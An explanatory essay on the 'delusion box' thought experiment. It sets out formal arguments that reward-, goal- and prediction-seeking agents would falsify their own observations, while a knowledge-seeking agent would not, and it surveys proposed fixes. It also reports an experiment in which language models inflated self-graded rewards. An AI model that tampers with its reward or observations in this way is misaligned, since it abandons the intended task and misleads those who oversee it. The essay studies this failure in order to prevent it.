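# Knowledge-Seeking Agents and the Delusion Box

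## What a delusion box is, and how the agents that meet it choose their actions

A delusion box is an imagined device that sits between an agent and its world and lets the agent rewrite its own observations before it receives them. An agent here is anything that takes actions and gets observations back, such as a robot, a game-playing program, or a mathematical rule for choosing actions. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau introduced the device in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They concluded that agents seeking reward, a goal or correct predictions would use the box constantly, while an agent seeking knowledge would not. The paper and its companion, on agents that can modify their own code, won that year's Solomonoff AGI Theory Prize.

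The worry behind the box is that an agent may change its readings instead of the thing they measure. Suppose a designer wants a robot to keep a room at 20 degrees. The designer has to state that aim in terms the robot can check, which here means the reading on its thermometer. Heating the room brings the reading to 20, but so does standing the thermometer in warm water or changing the software that reports the number. If tampering with the reading is easier than heating the room, a robot that is good at its stated aim will do that and leave the room cold.

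Ring and Orseau begin with a robot that earns reward for moving forward and avoiding obstacles and soon discovers that driving in circles scores best. The robot's score still depends on where it really goes. The delusion box models a more drastic shortcut, in which the agent gets a high score by changing its own inputs. When the score is a reward, researchers call this wireheading, which means raising one's reward signal by interfering with the signal or its source instead of doing the intended task. The name comes from an experiment that Olds and Milner published in 1954, in which rats neglected eating to activate a wire into their brains' pleasure centres. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) describes the delusion box as in a sense a formal version of wireheading. The box is also broader, because it can alter everything the agent observes and not only its reward.

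### Beliefs about an unknown world

Ring and Orseau need an exact account of how an agent learns and chooses before they can say what it would do with a delusion box. Their agent and its environment take turns. The agent outputs an action, and the environment returns an observation. The history, written h, is the record of all actions and observations so far.

The agent does not know which environment it is in. Each candidate is a computer program that takes the agent's actions as input and prints observations. At the start, the agent assigns every such program q a probability ρ(q), its prior. A program is consistent with a history if, given the actions so far, it prints exactly the observations so far. After each observation, the agent permanently rules out every program that would have printed something else. It then scales up the probabilities of the remaining programs so that they again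 sum to one, which gives its posterior. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares such a reasoner to a video-game player who holds every possible game in his head and rules out the ones that do not match what he sees.

Suppose four programs have priors 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and the agent presses a switch. Under the most likely program the lamp stays dark, and under the other three it lights up. The lamp lights up, which rules out the most likely program and leaves a total prior weight of 1/2. Dividing by that weight gives the other three programs posteriors of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Ring and Orseau write ρ(h) for the remaining weight before this division. It can only shrink as the history grows, and their knowledge-seeking agent tries to make it as small as possible.

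Entropy measures how uncertain the agent still is. For probabilities p it equals −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. It is zero when one program has all the probability, and largest when every program is equally likely. In the example it starts at 1.75 bits and falls to 1.5 when the lamp lights up. The agent thought the lamp was equally likely to stay dark, but then only one program would have survived and the entropy would have dropped to zero.

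If the programs are deterministic, the agent learns by eliminating those that predicted the wrong observation. If the world involves real chance, the programs need to assign probabilities to observations, and the agent adjusts their weights. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017), the agent multiplies each program's weight by the probability that program assigned to the observation, divided by the probability the agent's whole weighted mixture assigned to it. Programs that assigned the observation a higher probability than the mixture did therefore gain weight at the expense of those that assigned it a lower one, and only a program that assigned it zero probability is eliminated.

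### The rule for choosing an action

Beliefs alone do not pick an action. Ring and Orseau give a rule in three lines, where t is the present step, ha is the history with action a added, hao is the same with observation o added as well, and |h| is the length of a history:

chosen action = the a that maximizes vₜ(ha)

vₜ(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · vₜ(hao)

vₜ(h) = w(t, |h|) · u(h) + maxₐ vₜ(ha)

In the top line, the agent chooses the action with the highest value. The middle line defines an action's value as an average over the possible next observations, weighted by their probability. The bottom line defines the value of a history as the weighted utility at that step plus the value of the best next action. Since the middle and bottom lines refer to each other, the calculation runs forward through a tree of possible futures, taking the best branch where the agent acts and the average where it receives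 an observation. Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014), in *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, compare this to an idealized chess computer that thinks through every combination of moves. Unlike the chess computer, the agent also has to consider every possible set of rules for the game.

The prior ρ determines what the agent expects. The probability of seeing o next is the share of surviving weight held by programs that would print o. The utility function u defines the agent's goal by scoring each history. The horizon function w sets how much a score at a future step counts from the agent's current step, and so how far ahead the agent plans. The agent needs no separate instruction to explore. It picks each action only after seeing the previous observation, so an action that adds no utility now can still have a high value if the observation it brings would let the agent choose better later.

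The utility function takes as input a history of the agent's actions and observations, so the state of the world affects utility only through what the agent observes. A delusion box can therefore change the agent's utility by altering its observations, even if the rest of the world stays the same.

The best-known agent of this form is AIXI, which seeks reward. Its prior gives a program of n bits the weight 2⁻ⁿ, so it starts out treating simpler worlds as more likely. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) presents AIXI as a candidate for a mathematical definition of the AI problem. AIXI is incomputable, meaning that no computer can carry out its calculation. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that no program can even converge on AIXI's choices, however long it runs, though a program can do so for a version whose choices may be slightly worse than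 optimal. Theorists use such agents anyway because, as Ring and Orseau say in a footnote, only incomputable agents are guaranteed to find the optimal strategy, and that guarantee helps to define the limits of computable ones.

For each of their agents, Ring and Orseau also define a version that does not learn because it already knows the true environment. They do this by replacing ρ with the true environment in the middle line of the rule. They expect each learning agent to eventually behave like its non-learning version, and some of their arguments, including the one about knowledge-seeking, strictly apply only to the non-learning version. This expectation is not safe in general. Aslanides and colleagues list two known flaws of AIXI: it does not explore enough to guarantee optimal behaviour even in the long run, and a bad prior can make it perform poorly forever.

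### Building the box

Hutter defined AIXI as separate from its environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call it a Cartesian dualist because nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite the rule it uses to choose actions. Ring and Orseau consider this separation unrealistic. They argue that any real-world agent will have considerable control over its immediate surroundings, including whatever carries information to its sensors.

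They therefore split the environment into two parts, an inner environment, which is the real world, and a delusion box through which everything from the inner environment must pass. What the agent observes is

o = d(a, o_inner)

where o_inner is what the inner environment put out and d is the box program, a function that turns one observation into another. The agent writes this program itself. Each of its actions has two components, a box program for the current step and an ordinary action for the inner environment. The inner environment responds to the ordinary action, the box applies the program to that response, and the agent receives the result. At the start the box runs the identity function, which passes everything through unchanged, so an agent that never touches the box lives in a normal world.

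Suppose the heating robot's inner environment puts out "14 degrees, reward 0.1". The identity program delivers that message unchanged. Another program could change only the reward, to 1, so the robot would collect full reward while still observing that the room is at 14 degrees. A third could discard the message and print "20 degrees, reward 1" at every step, whatever happened in the room. The robot can choose any of the three programs at each step.

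The agent does not know at the outset that the box exists or that its actions have two components. Worlds with a delusion box are among the programs in its prior, and it learns about the box as it learns about anything else, by acting and checking which programs remain consistent with what it observes. Ring and Orseau write P(DB) for the probability the agent assigns to being in a world with a delusion box.

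Other researchers have since built simpler versions. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) keeps the function d but applies it only to rewards, and makes it part of the state of the world instead of part of the action. If an agent sets its reward sensor to always report 1, the world enters a state in which d returns 1 for any true reward. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration, has a grid with one tile that lets the agent modify its sensors, so that every reward it sees becomes the largest whole number the software can safely handle, roughly 10¹⁶. These versions can falsify only the reward, while Ring and Orseau's box can falsify the whole observation, which matters for agents that care about something other than reward.

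### What the arguments take for granted

Ring and Orseau's arguments describe what an agent does once it has found a delusion box. They assume that the agent has already explored, and that P(DB) has risen as high as each argument requires. This assumption matters because an agent that doubts the box exists may reasonably stick to the ordinary world. AIXI is also known to explore too little, so an agent could go through its whole life without finding the box.

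Ring and Orseau also assume that the inner environment has no access to the box program. It can respond to the agent's ordinary actions, but not to the agent's use of the box to change its own observations. They make this assumption partly for simplicity and partly to stress how much control an agent has over what is nearest to it.

In this first setting, nothing in the world can alter or delete the agent's code, so the agent can blind itself without risk. The second half of the 2011 paper drops this assumption and lets the environment read and write the agent's program, which makes self-delusion dangerous.

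The framework also assumes that the true environment is among the agent's programs. Leike and Hutter call this a rather weak assumption for AIXI, because the set of candidates is so large, but it fails in some cases. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that a world containing a second AIXI is incomputable, so no program on the first one's list describes it. An agent that is a physical part of its world has a more basic difficulty, which *Embedded Agency* stresses. It is smaller than the world and cannot hold even one fully accurate model of it. Muehlhauser and Hibbard maintain that results like Ring and Orseau's do not need infinite computation, because a finite variant of AIXI would be enough for a world with a finite amount of information. That seems right, but unlike a learner of ordinary size, such a variant still has room for every hypothesis it might need.

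### Four agents and the standing of the results

Ring and Orseau put four agents in front of the box. All of them follow the three-line rule, and they differ only in utility and horizon:

- The reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, takes that reward as its utility, and counts every step up to a fixed horizon equally.
- The goal-seeking agent gets utility 1 at the step when its observations satisfy a fixed goal, which can happen only once, and each step of delay halves what that is worth.
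- The prediction-seeking agent gets utility 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, with the same horizon as the reinforcement-learning agent.
- The knowledge-seeking agent has utility −ρ(h), counted only at one fixed distance into the future, so it does best by ruling out as much of its prior as it can by then.

(Strictly, the framework asks for utilities between 0 and 1, and −ρ(h) is negative. Adding 1 to it would repair this without changing any choice.)

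The 2011 paper presents its claims about these agents as a numbered series of "statements", each followed by "arguments". Ring and Orseau chose those words over "theorems" and "proofs", and say that they give proofs where possible. Hibbard, restating the work soon afterwards, judged that the arguments "are not complete proofs though they are written formally", so each step needs checking. He also observed that they do not depend on AIXI's prior and apply to any way of assigning probabilities to histories, so they cover a wide class of agents.

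## Why agents seeking reward, a goal or correct predictions stay in the box

The reinforcement-learning agent is the simplest case. A box program that replaces its reward with 1 gives it the maximum reward at every step, so an agent that is certain the box exists can do no better than to use it. An agent that is unsure must weigh the box against ordinary work, and Statement 1 of Ring and Orseau limits how much doubt can keep it working.

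### How sure the reward-seeking agent has to be

Let P be short for P(DB), and let r be the average reward per step that the agent expects in a world with a box if it leaves the box alone. Suppose it tries to forge its reward. If the box exists, it earns 1 per step. If not, assume the worst, that the attempt earns nothing. Forging is then worth at least P per step. Now suppose it leaves the box alone. If the box exists, it earns r. If not, assume the best, that ordinary work earns the full 1. Ordinary work is then worth at most P·r + (1 − P). Forging is certain to be the better choice when

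P > P·r + (1 − P), which rearranges to P > 1/(2 − r)

For r = 0.5, the threshold is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. It rises to about 0.91 for an agent that earns 0.9 by ordinary work and falls to 0.5 for one that earns nothing. Hibbard points out that exploration can bring P arbitrarily close to 1, so any agent that earns less than full reward will cross its threshold if it explores enough.

Ring and Orseau say the agent uses the box "no later than" this point. It may well do so earlier, because both assumptions favour ordinary work. If ordinary work earned 0.5 whether or not the box existed, the threshold would fall from 0.67 to 0.5. If trying the box also lost no reward in a world without one, any probability above zero would be enough. That may be close to the truth, since each action contains both a box program and an ordinary action, so the agent can keep working while using the box.

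The agent has no reason to keep working, though. With full reward guaranteed, every ordinary action is equally good, and Ring and Orseau's rule breaks ties in alphabetical order. Whether the heating robot still heats the room therefore depends only on how its designer labelled the actions.

Africa and Ting (2025) prove a related result in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* for an agent that already knows how its rewards arise. If the agent has a forging action that always produces an observed reward of 1, and every honest action has an expected reward of at most r, where r is below 1, then forging is better by at least 1 − r in every state, however much weight the agent gives to the future.

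They then tested the idea on two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which graded their own answers and received the grade as their reward. After 500 rounds of training on one-sentence news summaries, Llama's reward was about 0.95 and its accuracy about 0.05. With an outside score as the reward, its accuracy was about 0.20. Some of the inflation was overconfidence, since the models' grades on summaries still exceeded their accuracy by about 0.55 when the grades did not affect the reward, compared with 0.92 when they did. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic too, but still got 75% of the sums right. Training strengthened whatever earned the models reward, which here was a high grade, and they did not reason their way to forgery as Ring and Orseau's agent does.

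### A forged goal arrives sooner

The goal-seeking agent gets less value the later it reaches its goal, so Statement 2 compares the length of the shortest string of observations that would satisfy the goal with the length of the sequence of actions that would achieve it without the delusion box.

Suppose the heating robot's goal is to see three readings of 20 degrees in a row. A box program can start printing those readings immediately, so forging them takes three steps. Heating the room takes seven steps before the first 20-degree reading, so getting three real ones takes ten. Forging is worth 2⁻³, or 1/8, if the box exists, while heating the room is worth 2⁻¹⁰, or 1/1024. If P is the probability the robot gives to the box existing, it will forge the readings once P/8 exceeds 1/1024, which happens when P is above 1/128, or slightly less than one per cent.

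In general the threshold is 2^(f − l), where f is the length of the forged string and l is the length of the honest route. Each step that forging saves halves the threshold. If forging saves no time, the threshold is 1 and the agent has no reason under this argument to use the box. The calculation also assumes that the honest route is equally long whether or not the box exists.

Ring and Orseau conclude that every agent except the knowledge-seeking one will use the box constantly. That claim is too strong for the goal-seeking agent, which can reach its goal only once. After that, no action gains it anything, so it has no more reason to stay in the box than to leave it.

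### Why the prediction-seeking agent blinds itself

Statement 3 follows from a limit on how many errors the prediction-seeking agent can make. The agent predicts whichever observation has the most weight among its surviving programs. If it is wrong, the observation it received had at most half of the total weight, so each error removes at least half of what was left. The true program always survives, so the total can never fall below that program's prior. If the prior is 1/1024, the agent can make at most ten errors ever, because ten halvings bring the total down to 1/1024.

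Together, the worlds with a delusion box have a larger prior than the true world alone. If their combined prior is 1/8, then by the same reasoning the agent needs about three errors to become convinced that it is in some world with a box, but it may need ten to learn which one. Ring and Orseau say that as soon as the box worlds hold more than half of the surviving weight, the agent will program the box to print something predictable, such as an endless row of zeros. Every box world gives the same forecast for that program, whatever its inner environment, so the agent can now predict all its observations without making the other seven errors.

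This argument is looser than the ones for reward and goals because Ring and Orseau do not compare the value of using the box with the value of leaving it alone. The limit of ten errors also holds outside the box. An agent that had finished learning a deterministic world would predict it perfectly and gain nothing from a row of zeros, so the box is most useful to an agent that still has a lot to learn. Ring and Orseau's non-learning version of this agent plans with full knowledge of the true environment, but it needs the box because it still makes its predictions from the prior. If it used its full knowledge to predict, it would never make an error.

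A reinforcement-learning agent can forge only its reward and leave the rest of its observation intact, so the heating robot can still see how cold the room is. The prediction-seeking agent has to shut out the world, because it must predict the whole observation and might get wrong anything it lets through from the inner environment. The goal-seeking agent must likewise overwrite whatever its goal depends on. Ring and Orseau compare use of the box to human drug use, and find that the comparison fits the agents that blind themselves better, since the reinforcement-learning agent can still reason and receive information from the world.

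### The dark room

Critics have raised much the same objection to the free-energy principle, a theory of the brain developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. It holds that living things act to keep their surprise low, where surprise measures how improbable their sensations are under their model of the world. If so, the critics argue, an animal should find a dark, silent room and never leave. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) debate the objection in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, which is written as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark).

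Friston replies that surprise exists only relative to a model. An organism minimizes H(s | m), its average surprise given its model m, rather than H(s), the entropy of the sensations themselves, which is low in a dark room. The model includes everything that evolution and experience have built into the organism's body and brain. An animal whose model predicts a rich and changing world finds the dark room surprising and leaves. Some cave animals stay in the dark because they have evolved to expect it.

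Thornton worries that this makes the principle true by definition. He imagines four camera robots minimizing surprise at a football match when a pink blob appears in the picture. One crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's outline, one does nothing, one wanders off until it finds a tartan flag, and one recognizes a pink elephant and flees. The robots differ only in how they assign probabilities, so with a free choice of model almost any behaviour counts as reducing surprise. Friston accepts the tautology, compares it to the one in natural selection, and answers that selection would leave only the robot with the lowest average surprise.

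His reply does not give the prediction-seeking agent a reason to leave the box. That agent's expectations are just its posterior, which it revises after every observation. Even if it began by expecting a rich world, it would soon learn to expect zeros after seeing a row of them, and it knows in advance what its own program will print. To leave, it would need expectations that evidence could not weaken. *Controlled Optimism* (Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, 2020) proposes something like this for animals, whose predictions about their bodily needs can be innate and very confident.

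They were answering Sun and Firestone (2020), who pointed out in *The Dark Room Problem* that hunger in a dark room is itself quite predictable, so a pure minimizer of prediction error has no reason to go and eat. In a further reply, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone object that a fixed prediction of being well fed is really a desire. That is a problem for anyone who hopes to explain the mind by prediction alone. A designer of agents can install desires, but then has to specify what the agent should desire and how it can tell whether it has what it desires.

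Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) offer a different way out in *Curious Inferences*. An agent that minimizes error over the long run should explore now so that it can predict better later, and their formula for this includes a term that rewards expected information gain, the expected fall in the agent's uncertainty. This long-run argument fails in Ring and Orseau's setting because the box can print zeros indefinitely, so knowledge of the outside world never improves the agent's predictions. The information term could lead the agent to leave the box, but it rewards learning, and the prediction-seeking agent has no such term. The problem also comes up in practice. *Free Energy Projective Simulation*, a 2024 paper on an agent of this kind (*FEPS*), reports that the conventional rule would keep the agent where it expects the least surprise, and changes a scaling parameter so that the agent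 prefers actions likely to improve its model.

### Computing utility from a model of the world

Most designers want an agent that does some ordinary task without having an incentive to forge its observations. Hibbard proposes changing the input to the utility function. His agent infers a model of the environment from its history, then computes utility from the state of the world according to that model. He gives the example of his dogs, whose happiness matters to him. When they are out of sight, he judges that they are resting in the kitchen, and he would avoid any delusion that stopped him from knowing how they really were.

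In one of his two worked examples, a switch takes a new random setting every fourth step and keeps it until the next change. The agent can observe the switch, or use a simple delusion box to show itself any setting it chooses. It gets utility 1 whenever its last action matches the switch's current setting. An agent that watches the switch is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, so it averages 0.875. An agent that always uses the box can only guess, so it averages 0.5. Forged observations do not help because the agent builds its model from its actions as well as its observations. It knows that it wrote them, so they give it no information about the switch.

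This rules out staying in the box permanently, but not visiting it. The agent needs only one true observation after each random change to earn 0.875, so it could spend the other three steps deluded without earning less. In Hibbard's other example, the world has a 1% chance of departing from its usual pattern at every step, so the agent's estimates become less accurate when it stops observing. He acknowledges that in a fully deterministic world, the agent has no incentive to keep observing once it has an accurate model. That seems fairly harmless, since the agent would still be acting on the real world, but it would not notice if its model were wrong.

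The main assumption is that the designer can describe the task before the agent has a model. Hibbard's agent starts with a specification, such as "John Smith is healthy", and searches its learned model for a match. If it finds none, it fails or keeps searching. The approach therefore needs some prior knowledge of the environment, and Hibbard says it will not work in arbitrary environments. It also needs an accurate model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) responds that an agent with a bad model has simpler ways to fail than wireheading, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself.

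The specification must also match the right thing. If "the temperature" matches the thermometer's output in the agent's model, the agent will forge that output as before. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter show formally that a utility function over states of the world removes the incentive to do this only if it ignores the state of the delusion box. Hibbard has shown how his method solves the problem in specific cases but has not proved that it does so in general. He acknowledges this limitation, and Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) also note it in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*.

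### Treating reward as evidence

Some tasks, such as making people happy, are hard to specify, so Everitt and Hutter let their agent learn the task from its rewards. They assume that there is a true utility function that the agent does not know, and that an uncorrupted reward equals that function's value for the current state of the world. A reward is then evidence about what the agent should do.

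Treating reward as evidence about the true utility function changes nothing by itself, because an agent can forge evidence too. Suppose a chess-playing agent can steer the game either to a neutral position or to a loss. It gives probability 2/3 to a utility function on which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to one on which losing is worth +1. The neutral position is worth 0 on both. The agent could lose on purpose and fix its reward sensor at 1. A reward of 1 after a loss fits only the second utility function, so the agent foresees that it will conclude losing was good, and it gives this plan the maximum value of 1. Everitt and Hutter prove that without a further constraint their agent values every action exactly as an ordinary reward-seeking agent does.

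Their constraint compares two of the agent's beliefs: how likely it is to observe each reward in a given state, and how likely the true utility function is to give that state that value. The agent may take an action only if the two agree in every state that the action might lead to. In the chess example, the agent is certain that the rigged sensor will show 1, but gives only a 1/3 chance that a loss is really worth 1. The constraint therefore forbids the plan. For the actions that remain, the value of an action a reduces to

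V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s), summed over all states s and utility functions u

where B(s | a) is the probability that a leads to state s, and C(u) is the agent's present probability that u is the true utility function. The observed reward has dropped out of the formula. Losing honestly is now worth (2/3)(−1) + (1/3)(1), or −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position. It can still learn from the reward it then receives. It just cannot choose an action in order to push its beliefs about the task in a convenient direction.

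Everitt and Hutter have to assume that the two beliefs agree whenever the sensors are accurate, that the agent always has at least one permitted action, and that its sensors stay accurate unless it deliberately tampers with them. They also assume that none of the candidate utility functions rewards delusion directly. To make the beliefs agree, a designer could calibrate them on a few states where the sensors are known to be accurate. Two such states were enough in a toy model with ten utility functions. In that model, the ordinary reward-seeking agent always chose a rigged sensor. Under most settings, the constraint limited the other agent to states with accurate sensors. The proof covers one action followed by one reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave longer sequences as an open question.

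Both proposals treat an observation as evidence about something else, so an agent gains nothing by forging it. The reinforcement-learning, goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents need only the right observation to get utility. An agent can write a reward of 1, three readings of 20 degrees or a row of zeros for itself without knowing anything about the world behind the box.

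## Why the knowledge-seeking agent studies the box and then leaves it

Ring and Orseau describe the knowledge-seeking agent as in many ways the opposite of the prediction-seeking one. It learns most when an observation violates its expectations, so it looks for observations it cannot predict. A delusion box provides a few of these while the agent is still learning what the box does. After that, the agent can predict everything the box will output, so it can learn more only from the world behind the box.

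### What the agent counts as knowledge

The agent's utility function is

u(h) = −ρ(h)

where ρ(h), as before, is the prior weight of the programs that have survived so far. The lowest it can go is the weight of the true program.

This surviving weight is also the probability the agent would have given, at the start, to seeing these observations after these actions. If the agent sees something it considered a 1-in-256 chance, programs with the other 255/256 of the weight predicted something else, and the agent can rule them out. As long as every program is deterministic, making the history improbable and eliminating rival programs are equivalent.

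The agent has to act before it knows what it will see, so it works with averages. An observation with probability p multiplies the surviving weight by p, and the agent expects that observation with probability p. On average, then, an action multiplies the weight by

Σ p²

summed over the possible observations. If the outcome is certain, the sum is 1 and the agent learns nothing. Two equally likely outcomes give 1/2, and four give 1/4. Two outcomes with odds of 90 to 10 give 0.82, which is not much better than certainty. The agent prefers actions with many outcomes that it considers about equally likely, and *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accordingly describes agents of this kind as having an intrinsic desire for surprise.

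Orseau also studied a version with the utility −log₂ ρ(h), which gains one bit each time the weight halves. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, notes that in deterministic worlds this version maximizes expected information gain, the expected fall in the entropy of its beliefs. The two versions can disagree about what to look at first. Suppose a cupboard is empty with probability 0.7 and otherwise holds one of six equally likely toys. Opening it multiplies the weight by 0.505 on average, while asking a question with two equally likely answers multiplies it by 0.5, so an agent with utility −ρ(h) would slightly prefer the question. But the cupboard yields 1.66 bits on average and the question only 1, so an agent with utility −log₂ ρ(h) would open the cupboard. Neither agent gains anything from looking at a box it fully understands.

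The horizon function counts utility only once, exactly m steps after the present. The agent therefore plans to know as much as possible by then and does not care how early it learns. Because the target moves forward with the present, an agent in a small world can keep putting off learning. Suppose it needs eight steps to learn everything and the target is twenty steps away. It can wait a step and still finish in time, and it can do the same at the next step. Waiting and learning are tied, so if the tie-breaking rule favours waiting, the agent never starts. An agent that considers every possible program should not have this problem as long as it has more to learn than m steps allow. In the small example that follows, the agent breaks ties in favour of whatever teaches it something now.

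### Four wirings and six drawers

Suppose the inner environment is a cabinet with six closed drawers, each either empty or holding a ball. There are 2⁶ = 64 possible cabinets. When the agent opens a drawer, the cabinet outputs 1 for a ball and 0 for an empty drawer.

The delusion box accepts three programs. "Pass" delivers the cabinet's output unchanged. A and B each replace that output with a fixed digit, 0 or 1, but the agent does not yet know which digit each one prints. The box therefore has four possible wirings. Pairing these with the 64 possible cabinets gives 256 combinations, all deterministic, and the agent assigns each a prior of 1/256.

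The agent might proceed as follows:

| Step | What the agent does | Combinations left | ρ(h) | ρ(h) if it uses only A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sends A | 128 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | Sends B | 64 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 3 | Passes, opens drawer 1 | 32 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 4 | Passes, opens drawer 2 | 16 | 1/16 | 1/4 |
| 5 | Passes, opens drawer 3 | 8 | 1/32 | 1/4 |
| 6 | Passes, opens drawer 4 | 4 | 1/64 | 1/4 |
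| 7 | Passes, opens drawer 5 | 2 | 1/128 | 1/4 |
| 8 | Passes, opens drawer 6 | 1 | 1/256 | 1/4 |

For the first two steps, the agent learns as much from the box as from the cabinet. It thinks A is equally likely to print 0 or 1, so sending A halves the weight, just as opening a drawer would. At step 3 the box stops being useful. The 64 remaining combinations all have the same wiring and differ only in the cabinet, so each program's output is the same in all of them. The agent cannot tell them apart by sending A or B, however many times it does so, and the weight stays at 1/4.

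The agent could also open the drawers first, or alternate, because the box accounts for two of the eight steps in any order. An agent that never tried the box would learn the whole cabinet but still be left with four possible wirings. Its weight would stop at 4/256, or 1/64, which is four times the weight it could have reached by studying the box too. The knowledge-seeking agent therefore has a positive reason to try the box.

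When the agent does so depends on what other actions are available. If one action showed the contents of two drawers at once, it would cut the weight to a quarter, while A or B would only halve it. With one step left before its target, the agent would look in the drawers and leave the box alone.

A prediction-seeking agent in the same world would not leave the box, because after step 1 it can send A forever and predict every observation correctly. A reward-seeking agent needs to assign the box a high probability, P(DB), before it forges its reward, and each increase makes forging more attractive. The knowledge-seeking agent, by contrast, is most interested in the box while it is still unsure whether the box exists and how it works.

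### From the example to Statement 4

In Statement 4, Ring and Orseau claim that the optimal knowledge-seeking agent "will not consistently use the delusion box". They write Q_B for the set of all environments with a delusion box, including the true environment, q_b. As in the argument about prediction, every environment in Q_B predicts the same observations when the agent sends a program that prints zeros. Seeing the zeros can therefore rule out environments without a box, but none with one. By sending such programs, the agent can reduce the total weight of the remaining environments to ρ(Q_B), but no lower.

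The weight of the true environment, ρ(q_b), is still less than the weight of the whole set, ρ(Q_B). To close this gap, the agent has to find out which inner environment it is in. Ring and Orseau say that using the box would prevent this, and conclude that the agent will avoid it. They call this essentially the reverse of their argument about prediction. The knowledge-seeking agent avoids the box because of the same agreement among box worlds that attracts the prediction-seeking agent.

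The limit they give needs adjusting when the agent does not know how the box works. In the cabinet example, every combination includes a box, so ρ(Q_B) is 1, but two steps of play reduce the weight to 1/4. The correct limit is the combined weight of all the environments whose boxes work like the true one. The rest of the argument still holds, because this combined weight is still larger than that of the true environment alone.

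Their last step overlooks box programs that don't hide the world. Suppose the box also accepted a program that swapped 0 and 1. An agent that knew this could open a drawer, see a 0 and conclude that the drawer held a ball. It would learn exactly as much as it would with "pass", so it would have no reason to prefer either program, and the alphabetical tie-break might make it use the swapping program at every step. It would then be using the box constantly without deluding itself. The agent avoids any program that destroys information it could have learned from. If a program overwrote only the reward and left a thermometer reading intact, the agent would lose whatever it could have learned from the reward, which might be nothing if the reward always followed from the temperature.

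The argument also depends on the box having little content of its own. If there were 64 possible wirings and only four possible inner environments, the agent would spend six steps studying the box and two studying the inner environment. If the box played an endless deterministic film that the agent had never seen, the agent could keep learning for as long as it watched. Ring and Orseau's box has no such film, because the agent writes everything the box adds to the observations. They also expect the inner environment to be more complex than the box, and say that their agent is interested in every part of its environment but especially in the inner one.

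### Why knowledge is hard to fake

Orseau explained this informally in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2013 interview published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He says an agent can easily fake a reward by manipulating its environment, but it cannot fake knowledge. It cannot put new knowledge into the environment because "it already knows what it would introduce, so it's not new knowledge". In the cabinet example, the agent can make the box print a 1 whenever it likes. After step 2, it knows that the 1 comes from its own program, so it learns nothing about the drawers from the digit.

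This explanation assumes that the agent takes its own action into account when it forms its expectations. Ring and Orseau mention a related agent that gets utility 1 each time its observation differs from its prediction, and say that it cannot use the box to maximize its utility either. That is right if the agent predicts after choosing the box program. If it had to predict first, it could write a program that printed something else, and would get utility 1 at every step without learning anything. The utility −ρ(h) does not have this loophole, because ρ(h) is the probability of the observations given the actions, and the actions include the box programs.

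Orseau also warns in the MIRI interview against taking knowledge-seeking to mean learning to predict all possible futures. An agent with that aim might jump into a trap, a situation it cannot leave and where its actions make no difference. Every observation there would be the same, so the agent would predict perfectly. A knowledge-seeking agent assigns no value to such a move, because observations it already expects do not rule anything out.

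Orseau suggests, though he says he is not completely sure, that knowledge-seeking may be the only non-trivial utility function that nobody can satisfy by faking observations. Hibbard's agent with a model-based utility function looks like another candidate, since it gains nothing from observations it knows it forged. But unlike Orseau's agent, which needs no task, it needs a designer to specify one.

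Hibbard objects that the knowledge-seeking agent's utility and horizon are very specialized, whereas designers want to avoid self-delusion in agents that do many kinds of work. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) finds a limited use for the design. An agent could take −ρ(h) as its utility during training, explore until it had a good model of its environment, and then switch to a utility function based on that model.

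### An agent that already knows the answer

Statement 4 is about the non-learning version of the agent, which plans with full knowledge of the true environment. Its utility still depends on the prior, so its utility is high when its observations would let a learner with that prior rule out many programs. It behaves like a teacher who knows the answer and chooses the experiments that will convince a class most quickly.

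A learning agent can choose differently from an informed one. Suppose the cabinet has a seventh drawer that had only a 1% chance of holding a ball but does hold one. The informed agent opens that drawer first because seeing the ball will divide the surviving weight by 100. The learning agent doesn't know the ball is there. It expects opening the drawer to leave 98% of the weight on average (0.99² + 0.01²), so it opens the other drawers first. With enough time, both agents will open all seven.

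In their discussion of the results, Ring and Orseau nevertheless say that, of the four learning agents, only the knowledge-seeking one will avoid using the box constantly. Statement 4 does not show this for an agent that is still learning.

If the agent plans to send only programs whose output it is certain about, ρ(h) stays unchanged. Replacing one step of that plan with an action whose outcome the agent is unsure about gives the plan a higher value, because Σ p² is less than 1 for that step and the surviving weight can never rise again. So as long as the agent could learn something about the inner environment before its target step, it will not plan to spend all its time on a box it understands. However, because the target step keeps moving, the agent might still keep putting off its departure, like the agent that always had time to wait.

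An agent that considers every program is never certain about the box. Some programs in its prior behave like an ordinary box for a thousand steps and then print something new. If the agent gives this a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening at the next step, sending the program again leaves 99.8% of the weight on average, while opening a drawer leaves 50%, so the agent opens the drawer. Once it has learned what the cabinet contains, it could return to the box because of its small remaining doubt, which Statement 4 allows.

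### Programs whose output the agent cannot foresee

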